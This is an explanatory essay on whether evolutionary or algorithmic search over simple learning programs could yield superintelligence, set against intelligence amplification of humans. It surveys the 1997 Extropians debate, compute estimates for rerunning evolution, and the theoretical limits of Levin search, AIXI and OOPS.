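# Could Repeated Search over Simple Learning Systems Produce Superintelligence, or Is Amplifying Human Minds More Plausible?

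## What is being asked, and the ideas behind it

The philosopher Nick Bostrom defined a superintelligence in *FAQ: superintelligence* (1998) as an intellect that greatly outperforms the best human brains in practically every field, including social skill and general wisdom. People have mostly considered two ways one might come into being. The first is to start with simple learning programs, then repeatedly vary them and keep the best, as natural selection did with animals. The second is to start with human minds, which already work, and raise their abilities through biology, implants or software.

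Researchers set different standards for superintelligence. Bostrom (1998), in *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, excluded companies and the scientific community because they are not intellects and do badly at many things a single person finds easy, such as holding a conversation in real time. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), mostly at Google DeepMind, compare the machine with large organisations of people in *From AGI to ASI*. That is a much higher standard, and a system could meet Bostrom's while still achieving less than a large laboratory does.

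### The exchange of October 1997

The search proposal appeared in an unusually simple form in October 1997 on the Extropians mailing list, an online forum for enthusiasts of radical technology. Bostrom opened the thread with a joke, *Genius dogs* (1997). Anyone with enough paper, time and patience can carry out any computation by hand, so a person who followed the right program fast enough could produce the same output as a superintelligence. Twenty poodles could do it too, if a trainer taught them to respond to coloured lights with a paw and used the majority's response.

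Bostrom's serious guess was that the program might be short enough to memorise. It might consist of a few facts about how to wire up a neural network (simple units joined by connections whose adjustable strengths are called weights) and a simple rule for adjusting the weights. The rule might combine backpropagation, which changes each weight according to how much it contributed to the error, with Hebb's rule, which strengthens connections between units that are active together, and Infomax, which adjusts a network to preserve as much information about its input as possible.

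A day later, in *Re: Genius dogs* (1997), Bostrom turned the guess into a hypothesis. He proposed that someone of normal intelligence who knows the basics of programming could, after less than a week of instruction, program superintelligence on an arbitrarily powerful computer equipped with cameras, microphones and robot arms. The method might be a learning rule that fits on the back of an envelope, or a genetic algorithm, which breeds solutions by mutation and selection. A clever person might find it in a few months, perhaps in an afternoon. Bostrom thought nobody had done so, as far as he knew, because the algorithm would be "extremely inefficient and therefore practically useless".

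Within hours Damien Sullivan (1997) answered that the world already had such an algorithm: do many things, see what happens, keep whatever worked best, and repeat. Sullivan credited this recipe with producing living things, immune systems and working anthills. But Sullivan added that the tricks lay in how to represent ideas and how to select among them, and that it was unclear whether those belonged to the algorithm or to the hardware. Those choices matter because a search that alters a program one character at a time and a search that recombines working subroutines both follow the recipe, but one might finish in a week while the other would need longer than the age of the universe.

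Hal Finney (1997), another member of the list, asked what the first program would be, how many lines it would have, and what anyone would learn from running it. Finney's own best attempt used Tierra, Thomas Ray's artificial world of self-copying programs, with an instruction to stop once the average organism had grown large. Finney expected the result to be parasites living on other parasites, which would take years to study. It might even contain human-level minds, but the experimenter would have no way to recognise them. Earlier that day, Bostrom had granted a related point, that the programmer would need some automatic way to score intelligence.

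### The vocabulary, in one small example

Suppose a programmer wants a small neural network to recognise handwritten digits. The network is a *learner*, a program that changes its behaviour in response to data or experience. It guesses which digit an image shows, and a fixed rule then adjusts its weights to bring its output closer to the right answer. The learning rate sets the size of each adjustment. A rate that is too small leaves the network barely changed when the images run out, while one that is too large makes each correction undo the previous one.

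The programmer does not know the best learning rate, so makes ten copies of the network that differ only in that rate, from 0.0001 to 1, and trains each on the same images. The learning within one copy is the *inner loop*. Next the programmer tests all ten on a thousand images that none of them trained on. The share each gets right is the *fitness measure*, the score used to choose which candidates to keep. Suppose the rates 0.01 and 0.05 score highest. The programmer keeps those two, makes five variants of each with slightly higher or lower rates, trains the new ten from scratch and tests again. This cycle of varying and selecting is the *outer loop*.

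After twenty rounds, the programmer has scored 200 networks on the same thousand images, and the winner's score may be partly due to luck with those images. Measuring its ability accurately requires a *held-out test*, an evaluation on tasks not used to select it.

Nobody would expect superintelligence from this, because the outer loop can vary only a single number, and once that number has a good value there is nothing left to find. The proposal becomes interesting when the loop can also vary the wiring, the rule that adjusts the weights, and eventually the whole program. A *simple learner* is one whose starting rules fit in a short program and contain little human knowledge. The hope is that if the outer loop can vary enough, it could start with simple learners and produce superintelligence.

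The search also needs an *improver*, something that proposes the variants. In the example, the improver is a few lines of code that add random noise to the surviving rates, and it is no better at choosing changes in round twenty than in round one. If the surviving networks designed the next variants instead, and better networks designed better variants, the process would be *recursive self-improvement*, in which retained improvements make the system better at producing further improvements. Repeating a search does not by itself meet this definition, however long the search runs.

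### Three claims that need different evidence

"Simple search could produce superintelligence" can mean at least three things.

**It could work with unlimited computing.** Bostrom's hypothesis about the ordinary programmer makes only this claim. A theorem could establish it, and so could a convincing argument that some search process has already done the equivalent. Failed experiments are weak evidence against it, because a defender can always ask for a bigger computer. Finney had posed the puzzle with an infinitely fast machine, and Bostrom, in a passage that Finney quoted, doubted that such a machine was logically consistent. If it were connected to an ordinary PC, it could run any program and signal immediately if the program ever stopped, so the absence of a signal would show that the program never stops. The PC could then tell whether any given program stops, but Alan Turing had proved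 in 1936 that no ordinary computer can do this for every program. Reading "unlimited" as "any finite amount, however large" avoids this problem.

**It could work with computing that people will actually have.** The useful evidence here is estimates of how many FLOPs (floating-point arithmetic operations) a search would take, and experiments that show how far a search gets with a given number of them. Eric Drexler's estimate for evolving intelligence on nanocomputers, which the list also argued over, is an early attempt. Genewein and colleagues estimate that effective computing grows about tenfold a year, because hardware improves 1.5-fold, investment grows 2.5-fold and algorithms become three times as efficient. Ten more years of that growth would multiply effective computing by ten billion. But the figure for algorithms comes from training familiar kinds of neural networks and may not carry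 over to an evolutionary search. Hardware and investment alone give a factor of roughly half a million in a decade. That is enough for a search that needs a thousand times today's computing, but one that needs 10¹⁵ times as much would require a different idea.

**Its products would speed up the search.** Evidence for this claim has to show whether each gain makes the next one arrive sooner or cost less, after allowing for extra staff and hardware. Genewein and colleagues describe a possible loop in which AI systems speed up AI research, and the research produces faster and more numerous AI systems that speed it up again. Growth could then become hyperbolic, which means that the growth rate rises as the quantity grows, whereas exponential growth has a constant rate. They also call sustained hyperbolic growth a strong assumption, since friction usually bends such curves into an S, and they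 do not know where the bend would come for AI research.

If search can produce superintelligence with a realistic amount of computing, it can also do so with unlimited computing. Whether improvement would accelerate is a separate question. A search could reach superintelligence at a steady pace, and a system could speed up its own improvement for several rounds and then level off well below human intelligence.

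### The rival

*Intelligence amplification*, or IA, means raising the abilities of existing human minds. Biological methods range from drugs to genetic selection, such as choosing embryos by *polygenic score*, a prediction of a trait from the summed small effects of many genetic variants. Implants would connect the brain to electronics. *Whole-brain emulation*, or uploading, would run a scanned copy of a particular brain as a computer program. Bostrom pointed out that an upload running a thousand times faster than a biological brain could think a thousand times as many thoughts in the same period. He called this weak superintelligence and reserved "strong" for a mind of better quality. IA also includes tools, which in Bostrom's 1998 list meant wearable computers and information filters and now include AI assistants. Vernor Vinge, the mathematician and novelist who wrote *The Coming Technological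 Singularity* in 1993, was an early advocate of IA. The approach is attractive because human brains are already known to support general intelligence, but its supporters still have to show how much each method would improve them.

### Turing, Ashby and Good

The idea of improving a learner by selection is nearly as old as the computer. Turing (1950), in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, came to it by considering how long it would take to write a program that could pass for a person in conversation. He guessed that the program would need about a billion binary digits, and he wrote about a thousand digits a day. At that rate, sixty programmers could finish in fifty years if they never threw anything away. "Some more expeditious method seems desirable", he wrote, and proposed to program a child's mind and then educate it.

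Turing did not expect anyone to get the child machine right at the first attempt, so the experimenter would build one, teach it, see how well it learned, and try another. He compared this process to evolution, with the machine's structure as heredity, changes to it as mutation, and the experimenter's judgment as natural selection. He expected it to go faster than evolution, because an experimenter who can trace the cause of a weakness can probably think of a mutation to fix it. Turing's outer loop therefore includes an intelligent improver, the human experimenter, from the start. He tried one such machine and reported that he taught it a few things, but that his teaching methods were too unorthodox for the experiment to count as a success.

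*Design for an Intelligence Amplifier* (Ashby, 1956) relied more heavily on chance. W. Ross Ashby, a psychiatrist and one of the founders of cybernetics, argued that ideas are easy to produce, since any random source will eventually emit every answer, and that intelligence lies in selecting among them. A person can hand most of the selecting to a machine. For example, someone who chooses between two plumbers makes a one-bit choice, while the secretary who then finds the plumber's number among 50,000 others makes a 15.6-bit choice. Ashby's own device, the homeostat, applied this principle by trying random internal settings, from about 300,000, until four needles came to rest at the centre. Ashby had not worked out beforehand which settings would do this.

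Ashby's title can mislead a modern reader, because "intelligence amplification" now refers to improving human minds. His amplifier is a machine that searches, and he rejected the idea of improving people. The Romans, he wrote, may have thought of breeding stronger slaves, but such plans were "misdirected" because the great gain in power came from the steam engine.

Ashby also saw that the scheme could fail if the searcher had to try every combination. A problem with a thousand components, each of which can take a hundred values, would need 100¹⁰⁰⁰ trials, far too many even for a machine that tests a million combinations every microsecond. If the searcher can settle each component separately, 100,000 trials are enough, and at one a second they take little more than a day. The search is also easier if small changes in a design make small changes in its score, because the searcher can then tell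 when it is getting closer. Ashby thought that most natural and social problems had these properties. The realistic-computing claim depends on whether the space of possible learners has them too, which Sullivan later took for granted under the name "the tricks".

The third older idea is that machine improvement could accelerate. The statistician I. J. Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person in all intellectual activities. Designing machines is one of those activities, so the machine could design a better one, and Good concluded that an "intelligence explosion" would follow. His argument starts once the first such machine exists. He thought that designers would have to understand more about the human brain, or human thought, or both to build it, an approach quite different from blind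 search. Hall (2007), in *Self-improving AI*, reported that attempts over the following decades to build an AI that improves itself indefinitely had consistently failed, and that the hope had become known as the "bootstrap fallacy".

Bostrom's published argument also leaned towards imitating the brain. In *How Long Before Superintelligence?* he supposed that the human brain might use as few as two or three learning rules, and that engineers could copy them and let a machine learn as a child does. The main problem he saw was that human thought might depend on a vast amount of inborn wiring that evolution took aeons to find. In that case, copying the learning rules would not be enough, and people or a search process would also have to supply the wiring.

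### Where language models fall

A *language model* is a neural network trained to predict text, most of it written by people, and then trained further to do tasks. The core procedure is almost short enough to write on Bostrom's envelope: predict the next piece of text, measure the error, adjust the weights by backpropagation, and repeat for a very long time. In that respect, language models seem to support the case for simple learning systems.

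Language models depend too much on people to be a clear case of repeated search over simple learning systems. They learn from text that contains the notation, worked examples and corrected mistakes of many generations, so a model that learns algebra from it does not have to discover algebra. Human researchers also ran the outer loop by proposing network designs, choosing the data, comparing the results and keeping what worked. Genewein and colleagues judge that AI's automation of this research "has only just begun". Language models are not amplified human minds either, because building one does not make anyone more intelligent, although a person who works with one may get more done.

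It therefore matters whether the search may use human text. Under the *strict reading* of the search proposal, it may not, and the learner has to get its abilities from its own experience and from selection. Under the *broad reading*, human text is allowed, and the question is only whether repeated search over learners, including language models, can continue from there to superintelligence. A language model that improves its own code is evidence for the proposal under the broad reading but almost no evidence for it under the strict one.

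Turing wrote that if a teacher can communicate only through rewards and punishments, the amount of information the pupil receives cannot exceed the number of rewards and punishments given. His example was a child who had to learn a poem by guessing, with a blow for each wrong guess, and who would end up very sore. He wanted the machine to take instruction in a language, which puts the child machine on the broad side.

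The strict reading still has well-funded supporters. Ineffable Intelligence, a London company founded by David Silver, who led the work on DeepMind's Go program, wants to reach superintelligence through reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards for the results of its actions. Kahn (2026), in *Ineffable Intelligence adds six "cofounders"*, reported a valuation of $5 billion and a plan to use the methods behind DeepMind's game-playing programs. The British government's investment fund, Sovereign AI (2026), describes the aim as systems that learn "beyond the limits of human-generated data". Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, has co-founded Oak Lab with a similar purpose, according to Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*. People at these companies still design the training worlds and judge the results, so leaving out human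 text does not remove human researchers from the outer loop. FutureSearch, which publishes forecasts, has found no paper, demonstration or benchmark result from Ineffable, and its median forecast for the first is November 2027.

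## Natural evolution as evidence, and what repeating it would cost

Supporters of blind search can point to one success. Natural selection has no foresight and no theory of intelligence, and it produced people. Their argument is short:

1. Blind variation and selection produced human intelligence.
2. A computer can carry out variation and selection.
3. So a computer search could produce human-level intelligence too.

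The philosopher David Chalmers (2010) gave a version of this argument in *The Singularity*. He reasoned that if evolution produced human-level intelligence, then people can produce AI of that level "before long", meaning within centuries. He added that evolution did it "mechanically and nonmiraculously". Anyone who rejects that premise has to believe in supernatural help, some process that no machine can copy, or extraordinary luck. Like Turing, Chalmers expected intelligent experimenters to be much faster than evolution.

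*How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2012) separates two arguments from evolution. In the argument from problem difficulty, evolution's success shows that intelligence cannot be very hard to produce, so engineers will probably manage it by some method. The roboticist Hans Moravec reasoned this way when he pointed out that birds, bats and insects had shown that flight was possible long before anyone built an aeroplane. In the argument from evolutionary algorithms, engineers rerun the search itself on a fast enough computer. Only the second argument supports repeated search over simple learners, because the first allows engineers to succeed by understanding intelligence rather than searching blindly.

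Both arguments stop at the human level, since evolution has never produced a superintelligence. To go further, Chalmers used the idea of an extendible method, one that people can easily improve to produce more intelligent systems. If artificial evolution produced a human-level AI, its makers could probably soon improve the algorithm and run it for longer. An opponent could reply that human intelligence is already at a peak from which further improvement is hard, which Chalmers thought possible but not very plausible. Even if he is right, natural history provides little evidence that the systems a search produces would speed up the search, because greater intelligence did not give animals better mutations, at least until people took up breeding and genetics.

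### Drexler's two-year run

Eric Drexler, the engineer best known for proposing machines built from molecule-sized parts, tried to estimate what repeating natural evolution would require. John Clark relayed the estimate to the Extropians list after hearing it from Carl Feynman, and warned readers that it was third-hand. Drexler had not published the calculation.

His proposal was to fill a simulated world with very simple programs that must solve problems to get food. Better problem-solvers would leave more descendants, and after a few hundred million simulated years some would be intelligent. Drexler assumed this would take as much computation as simulating every brain that existed between the Cambrian explosion, 570 million years ago, and the arrival of humanity. He estimated 10³⁸ machine instructions, which a nanocomputer the size of a large factory could perform in about two years.

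To finish in two years, or 6.3 × 10⁷ seconds, the machine would have to carry out 1.6 × 10³⁰ instructions a second and replay natural history about 285 million times faster than it happened. Drexler expected the first assembler able to copy itself, which would make such computers possible, within the first two decades of this century, but nobody has built one.

In reply to Clark, Finney objected that brains do not become intelligent on their own. A frog's brain learns to predict how flies move because the frog has a tongue and there are flies to catch, and an ape needs hands, branches and a reason to jump between trees. The computer would therefore also have to simulate bodies and much of the biosphere. Going by volume alone, Finney estimated that this would multiply the computation by 10,000 to 100,000. That raises Drexler's total to between 10⁴² and 10⁴³ instructions, and his two years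 to between 20,000 and 200,000 years.

Bostrom thought this correction too large. He replied that brains are the most complex systems known, so a programmer could approximate muscles, trees and rivers with relatively little computation, even though they take up far more room. But he acknowledged that once the programmer simplifies the world, the total is no longer a certain upper bound, because nobody knows whether intelligence would still evolve in the simplified version. Bostrom also doubted that a realistic biosphere was the right setting. He suggested a strategic game in which many players could build things out of simulated objects, though he did not expect AI to arrive that way either.

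Shulman and Bostrom later made the same case at greater length. An environment designed to reward abstract reasoning would probably produce it with less computation than a copy of nature, where selection also rewards fast reflexes and good eyesight. They also considered letting the creatures control robots in the real world, so that the physics would not have to be simulated. But robots move in real time, so important steps in evolution might take millions of years to repeat.

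### Whether evolution was lucky

Bostrom's second objection in his message would apply even if the surroundings took no computation to simulate. He wrote that there are something like 10¹⁸ habitable planets and that, as far as anyone knows, intelligent life has evolved on only one. If the chance on each planet is one in 10¹⁸, an experimenter would need about 10¹⁸ faithful reruns of Earth's history for each success. That would increase Drexler's figure from 10³⁸ instructions to 10⁵⁶.

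Our own existence seems to give no reason to think that intelligence was likely to evolve. The reason is an *observation selection effect*, a bias that arises because some outcomes leave nobody to observe them. Shulman and Bostrom compared two possibilities. In one, most planets with life go on to produce human-level intelligence, and in the other, only one in 10¹⁰⁰⁰ does. Either way, everyone who can ask how likely intelligence is lives on a planet where it evolved.

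Whether that conclusion is right depends on an unsettled question about how to reason from one's own existence. Shulman and Bostrom illustrated the question with a coin toss. God tosses a fair coin and creates ten people if it lands heads, or a thousand if it lands tails, each in a numbered room. You find that you are in one of the first ten rooms. How likely is it that the coin landed heads?

Under the *self-sampling assumption* (SSA), you reason as if you were picked at random from everyone who exists. Your chance of being in one of the first ten rooms was 100% if the coin landed heads and 1% if it landed tails, so the probability of heads is now 100/101. The *self-indication assumption* (SIA) adds that your existence is evidence for possibilities with more people in them. This makes tails a hundred times as likely as heads before you see your room number. Seeing the number then shifts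 the odds towards heads by the same factor, so you end up at even odds.

The self-indication assumption (SIA) is almost enough by itself to save the evolutionary argument. If intelligence evolves easily, there are vastly more observers like us, so SIA multiplies the odds of easy evolution by about 10¹⁰⁰⁰, which no fossil evidence could outweigh. Many people will distrust such a strong result. By the same reasoning, someone who assigns any probability above zero to a universe with infinitely many observers like us must become certain of it.

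SSA gives no such boost, so people who prefer it have to look at the details of natural history. The most useful detail is *convergent evolution*, the independent appearance of the same ability in separate lineages. The selection effect guarantees that we find intelligence among our own ancestors, but not in octopuses. The last common ancestor of humans and octopuses lived at least 560 million years ago and was a tiny wormlike animal with an extremely primitive nervous system. Octopuses nevertheless developed memory, visual communication and tool use. Crows, whose line separated from ours about 300 million years ago, make tools, and one named Betty bent a straight wire into a hook to lift a bucket of food out of a tube. Elephants are another example, and their line separated from ours about 100 million years ago.

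This is fairly good evidence that getting from a primitive nervous system to a crow's brain did not take extraordinary luck, but it doesn't cover the steps before or after. Nervous systems evolved only once, according to Shulman and Bostrom, and the wormlike ancestor may have had some obscure feature that all its intelligent descendants depended on. Only the human line has gone from crow-level to human-level abilities. That may be because the first species to get there takes over the niche, or because the last step is hard. A crow's brain might also work in a way that does not scale up, much as a chess program can beat any person at chess but do nothing else.

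Earth is about 4.5 billion years old and has perhaps a billion habitable years left. The physicist Brandon Carter argued that this timing suggests intelligence evolved here by luck. If intelligence usually evolved much faster, we would probably have found ourselves on a younger planet. It would be a coincidence if the typical time were close to the lifetime of a star. The most likely remaining possibility is that intelligence usually takes far longer to evolve than a planet stays habitable.

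The same timing limits how many very improbable steps evolution had to pass. Shulman and Bostrom borrowed an illustration from the economist Robin Hanson, in which people have one hour to pick five locks by trial and error and we hear only from those who succeed. Some of the locks would normally take 10 or 100 hours. Among those who succeed, each hard lock takes about the same time, and about that much time is left at the end. If evolution had to pass a long series of very improbable steps, we should therefore expect to have arrived just before Earth became uninhabitable. Hanson calculated that with seven such steps, only 21% of the planets that produced intelligence would have done so as early as ours.

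The model also makes it likely that at most one very improbable step occurred in the 6 million years since the human and chimpanzee lineages split. Bostrom had made a related argument in *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, that this period was too short for evolution to encode much specific knowledge in the human brain. Neither point rules out luck altogether, since a single step can be arbitrarily improbable without changing the dates. Shulman and Bostrom concluded that, under SSA, selection effects weaken the evolutionary argument but do not cripple it.

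Luck matters much less if computing is unlimited. A large enough computer could simulate 10¹⁰⁰⁰ planets until intelligence evolved on one of them. So if evolution is a mechanical process that a computer can simulate, natural history is strong evidence that search could reach human intelligence with some finite amount of computing, though this argument doesn't establish how much.

### Two later estimates

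Shulman and Bostrom estimated that the world's animals have about 10²⁵ neurons in total. There are about 10¹⁹ insects, and if each had as many neurons as a fruit fly, 10⁵, together they would have 10²⁴. Shulman and Bostrom multiplied that by ten to include all other animals. Humans hardly affect the total, because before farming they had fewer than 10¹⁸ neurons between them.

The computation needed to simulate a neuron depends on the level of detail. A very simple model takes about 1,000 FLOP per simulated second, and a model with realistic electrical behaviour takes 1.2 million. The most detailed models take up to 10,000 times more than that, while models that lump neurons together could take a thousandth as much as the simple kind. Shulman and Bostrom concluded that simulating a billion years of evolution in one year would require a computer capable of between 10³¹ and 10⁴⁴ FLOP per second.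 The lower figure looks like a mistake, since their own inputs multiply to about 10³⁴. The fastest computer at the time could perform 10¹⁶ FLOP per second, and they judged that another century of progress at the usual rate would not be enough.

Their count of 10²⁵ neurons also makes Drexler's figure of 10³⁸ instructions look low. Spread over 570 million years, that is about 6 × 10²¹ instructions a second, or one per neuron every half hour. Drexler must have counted far fewer neurons or assumed a very coarse simulation.

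A programmer could avoid much of nature's waste. A great deal of natural selection went into contests between parasites and immune systems, and evolution keeps producing mutations that have always killed their carriers. It often selected against intelligence, because a bigger brain needs more food and matures more slowly. A programmer could also skip the evolution of metabolism, since computers run on electricity. But Shulman and Bostrom could not say whether these savings would amount to 5 orders of magnitude, or 10, or 25, and they doubted that they would be enough.

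The best-known estimate came eight years later. Ajeya Cotra (2020), in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, a report she wrote at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, tried to predict how much computing it would take to train transformative AI, meaning AI that would change the world economy drastically. She used several quantities from biology as starting points, or anchors. The most expensive was the *evolution anchor*, the computing done by all animal brains from the first neurons to modern humans. Her derivation has four steps:

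1. Animals with neurons appeared about 600 million years ago, which is roughly 10¹⁶ seconds.
2. The typical ancestor was about as simple as a nematode, a tiny worm whose nervous system does perhaps 10,000 FLOP a second.
3. About 10²¹ such animals were alive at any one time, so together they did 10²⁵ FLOP a second.
4. Over the whole period that makes 10¹⁶ × 10²⁵ = 10⁴¹ FLOP.

The 10²⁵ in the third step is a rate of computing, and it matches Shulman and Bostrom's count of neurons only by coincidence. Cotra acknowledged that she had not investigated these inputs very thoroughly, and she treated 10⁴¹ as the middle of a wide range. She expected people to improve on evolution by using smaller populations and cleaner tests of ability, which would lower the estimate. But she also thought she might have left out something important that would raise it, such as the computing needed to simulate DNA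 in animals with hardly any neurons.

Cotra estimated a roughly 90% chance that about 10⁴¹ FLOP or less would be enough to train transformative AI with the methods of 2020. Her estimate covered any kind of training run, not only artificial evolution. One of her reasons was that AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for playing the video game StarCraft II, could do far more than the earliest animals with neurons, even though training it took less computation than animal brains performed in a single second of natural history.

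### What critics said, and what changed

Sempere (2022), in *A concern about the “evolutionary anchor” of Ajeya Cotra’s report*, repeated Finney's objection 25 years later. Cotra had counted neurons but left out the animals' environment, so repeating evolution might take many orders of magnitude more computation than estimated. A second critique, *Examining Evolution as an Upper Bound for AGI Timelines*, also argued that the bound might be far too low.

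By Cotra's figures, using as much computation on the worms' surroundings as on their brains would only double the total, which hardly matters for an estimate this rough. But that would leave 10,000 FLOP per second to simulate each worm's surroundings, fewer operations than a 1970s games console performed. 10⁴¹ remains a plausible estimate if worms can evolve towards intelligence in a world that crude, but not if they need realistic soil, chemistry and predators. Nobody has run the experiment at anything like the necessary scale.

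Cold Takes' *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines* accepted most of the specific criticisms of the report but still found it useful for setting limits on when transformative AI might arrive. That defence relies heavily on the evolution anchor, the highest of those limits, so Sempere's objection to the anchor also directly challenges the defence.

In a 2022 update, Cotra moved her median date for transformative AI from about 2052 to about 2040. According to the AI Prophecy Index, a website that tracks such predictions, she changed it because of the language model GPT-3, evidence on how models improve with scale, and rising investment, none of which concerns natural evolution.

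Even 2040 may be late. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026) traced most of the error to one number, the rate at which better algorithms reduce the computing needed. Cotra had assumed about 30% a year, and later data pointed to about 200%. She had warned that she had done "very little research" on that part. The retrospective also found that dropping the more exotic anchors barely changes the forecast. So the report's successes and failures as a forecast are almost no test of the evolution anchor. (The retrospective gives the anchor as 10⁴⁵ FLOP, which is 10,000 times Cotra's figure.)

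### The gap today

The largest training run known to Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks computing in AI, used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP to train xAI's Grok 4. Companies often don't publish these numbers, and some runs in 2026 were probably larger. A run ten times the size would make little difference to the comparison.

| Estimate | What it covers | Total operations | Multiple of Grok 4's training |
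|---|---|---|---|
| Drexler, via Clark | All brains since the Cambrian | 10³⁸ | 2 × 10¹¹ |
| Drexler with Finney's correction | Brains, bodies and surroundings | 10⁴² to 10⁴³ | 2 × 10¹⁵ to 2 × 10¹⁶ |
| Shulman and Bostrom, as printed | 10²⁵ neurons for a billion years | 3 × 10³⁸ to 3 × 10⁵¹ | 6 × 10¹¹ to 6 × 10²⁴ |
| Cotra | Animal brains since the first neurons | 10⁴¹ | 2 × 10¹⁴ |

A whole company's computers would not get much closer. Epoch AI estimates that at the end of 2025 OpenAI had access to computing power equal to 1.7 million Nvidia H100s, a common AI chip. At the peak speed given in Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation*, that hardware could perform about 10²⁹ operations a year. Reaching Drexler's total would take a billion years, longer than the stretch of history he wanted to replay, and reaching Cotra's would take a trillion.

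Growth in computing would take decades to close the gap. The computing used in the largest training runs has risen about fivefold a year since 2020, and at that rate a run would reach 10⁴¹ FLOP in about 20 years. But Epoch AI's *Data Insights* puts the growth in new AI computing capacity at only 2.5-fold a year, and training runs cannot outgrow the supply of chips forever. At 2.5-fold a year, it would take 36 years. Even that is implausible without far more efficient hardware, because with chips like OpenAI's, 10⁴¹ operations would use about as much energy as the sunlight that reaches Earth in 10,000 years.

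10⁴¹ FLOP has turned out to be a very loose upper bound on the computation needed to build AI by any method. Language models do a great deal of skilled work after about 10²⁶ or 10²⁷ FLOP of training. But they were trained on human text, and with backpropagation rather than random changes to the weights, so their success does not show that blind search takes little computation.

The size of the gap does not show that blind search is hopeless either, because 10⁴¹ FLOP is an estimate for natural evolution, which was not directed at producing intelligence. A blind rerun could need even more if the environment took a lot of compute to simulate or if Earth was unusually lucky. Feasibility depends on how much compute a better-designed search could save, which mathematical models of evolution and experiments in artificial evolution could help estimate. Saving ten orders of magnitude would leave 10³¹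 FLOP, or 20,000 times the compute used to train Grok 4. Saving fifteen would leave 10²⁶ FLOP, which is less than Grok 4's training used.

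## What can be proved about searching for learning programs

A programmer can search for a learner by trying programs directly, without simulating evolution. In 1973 the mathematician Leonid Levin worked out how to do this without knowing in advance which program is right. *The Fastest and Shortest Algorithm for All Well-Defined Problems* (Hutter, 2002) describes his method. It runs every possible program in parallel, gives each one a share of the computing time that halves with every extra bit of length, and checks every output until one is right.

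A simple version works in phases. In phase 10, the searcher runs each 3-bit program for up to 128 steps and each 9-bit program for up to 2. If no output passes the check, the searcher doubles every limit and starts again. The search therefore finds a successful program of L bits after about 2ᴸ × t steps in total, where t is the number of steps needed to run the program and check its output.

The factor 2ᴸ makes the method hopeless for all but tiny programs. 10²⁷ steps, about twice the number of operations xAI used to train Grok 4, is enough to run every program of about 90 bits, or eleven characters of text, for one step each. If each program must run for a million steps before it can be judged, the limit falls to 70 bits. If the programs are learners that each take 10¹² steps to train and test, it falls to 50 bits. Ten more years of growth in effective computing, at the rate Genewein and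 colleagues estimate, would add only 33 bits. A program that fits on Bostrom's envelope might be 200 characters long, which is 1,600 bits.

A richer programming language makes some programs much shorter. In a language with a single instruction for "train a neural network", many learning programs would be only a few dozen bits long, but people would have supplied the knowledge built into that instruction.

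Levin's method also needs a quick and reliable check. Factoring a number, for example, can be checked by multiplication, but nobody has such a check for superintelligence. Levin search therefore shows that, with unlimited computing, a simple search will find a superintelligent program if one exists and someone can write a test that only such a program passes.

### Hutter's two constructions

Hutter found a way to avoid multiplying the running time by 2ᴸ. His program spends a tenth of its time writing out all possible proofs and picking out those which show that some program solves the problem within some time limit. It spends another tenth calculating those limits for the input at hand. The remaining 80% goes on running whichever program has the lowest limit so far. If a program provably solves the problem within T steps, Hutter's program finishes within

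5 × T + d × (the time it takes to calculate T) + c

steps, where c and d do not depend on the input. For example, the usual way to multiply two n × n matrices takes about 2n³ steps. If a provably correct method exists that takes only n² log n, Hutter's program will come within a factor of five of it on large enough matrices, even if no mathematician ever discovers the method.

"Large enough" can mean very large, because the constant c doubles with each additional bit in the proof. A 1,000-bit proof makes c greater than 10³⁰⁰. Hutter also warned that the theorem "does not help at all" with poorly specified problems.

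Intelligence is a poorly specified problem, and Hutter's other construction, AIXI, is an attempt to specify it. AIXI is an ideal agent that considers every computable environment consistent with its experience, gives more weight to those with shorter descriptions, and takes the action with the highest expected reward. No computer can carry out this calculation, so *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* defines a limited version, AIXItl, which competes with all agents that are at most l bits long and take at most t steps per action. AIXItl first checks all proofs up to a certain length and keeps the agents that provably never overestimate their own future reward. At each turn, it runs all of these agents and takes the action chosen by the one with the highest estimate.

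By that measure, AIXItl does at least as well as every agent it keeps. But each action takes about 2ˡ × t steps, so matching 1,000-bit agents would take about 10³⁰¹ × t steps per action, and checking the proofs beforehand would usually take even longer. AIXItl also excludes agents that act well but have no proof of how well they will do, probably including every large neural network.

Even with unlimited computing, AIXI may not be ideal. It measures the length of a description in some programming language, and Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, proved that an unlucky choice of language can make it perform very badly. In one of their examples, AIXI starts out almost certain that any departure from a fixed routine will lead to zero reward forever. As long as the routine brings in some reward, AIXI never tries anything else, so it never discovers its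 mistake. In ordinary prediction, the choice of language adds only a limited number of errors, but Leike and Hutter proved that no such limit holds for AIXI.

### Schmidhuber's two machines

Levin's and Hutter's methods carry nothing over from one problem to the next. In *Optimal Ordered Problem Solver*, Hutter's colleague Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed a searcher called OOPS that works through a list of tasks and stores each program that succeeds. On each new task, it divides its time equally between programs that extend the latest successful one and entirely new programs. Either kind can reuse stored code or change the probabilities with which the search picks its next instructions. Schmidhuber proved that OOPS takes at most about eight times as long as the best possible searcher with the same initial assumptions about which programs are likely.

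Schmidhuber tested OOPS on the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. OOPS searched for a week on a personal computer and found no program that could handle more than three disks. Schmidhuber then had it start with an easier kind of task, writing a row of ones followed by an equal number of twos, which it solved in about 0.3 days. Within three more days it found a ten-instruction program that solved the puzzle for every size up to 30 disks. The 30-disk puzzle takes over a billion moves. The program began by making the instructions from the earlier solution more likely, which sped up the search about a thousandfold.

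This is a small but real example of a search producing something that made the search itself faster. The speedup depended on Schmidhuber choosing the easier task and raising the initial probabilities of useful instructions. OOPS cannot generate its own intermediate tasks, and a badly chosen sequence of tasks can take longer than the final task alone.

Schmidhuber also estimated the limits of OOPS. A computer with the mass of the Sun, running as fast as physics allows, might in one minute find a new 200-bit program that takes 10²⁰ steps to run. If the new program had to be 300 bits long, OOPS would still fail centuries from now. OOPS can therefore reach a complicated program only by first finding many simpler ones, each a short addition to what it already has.

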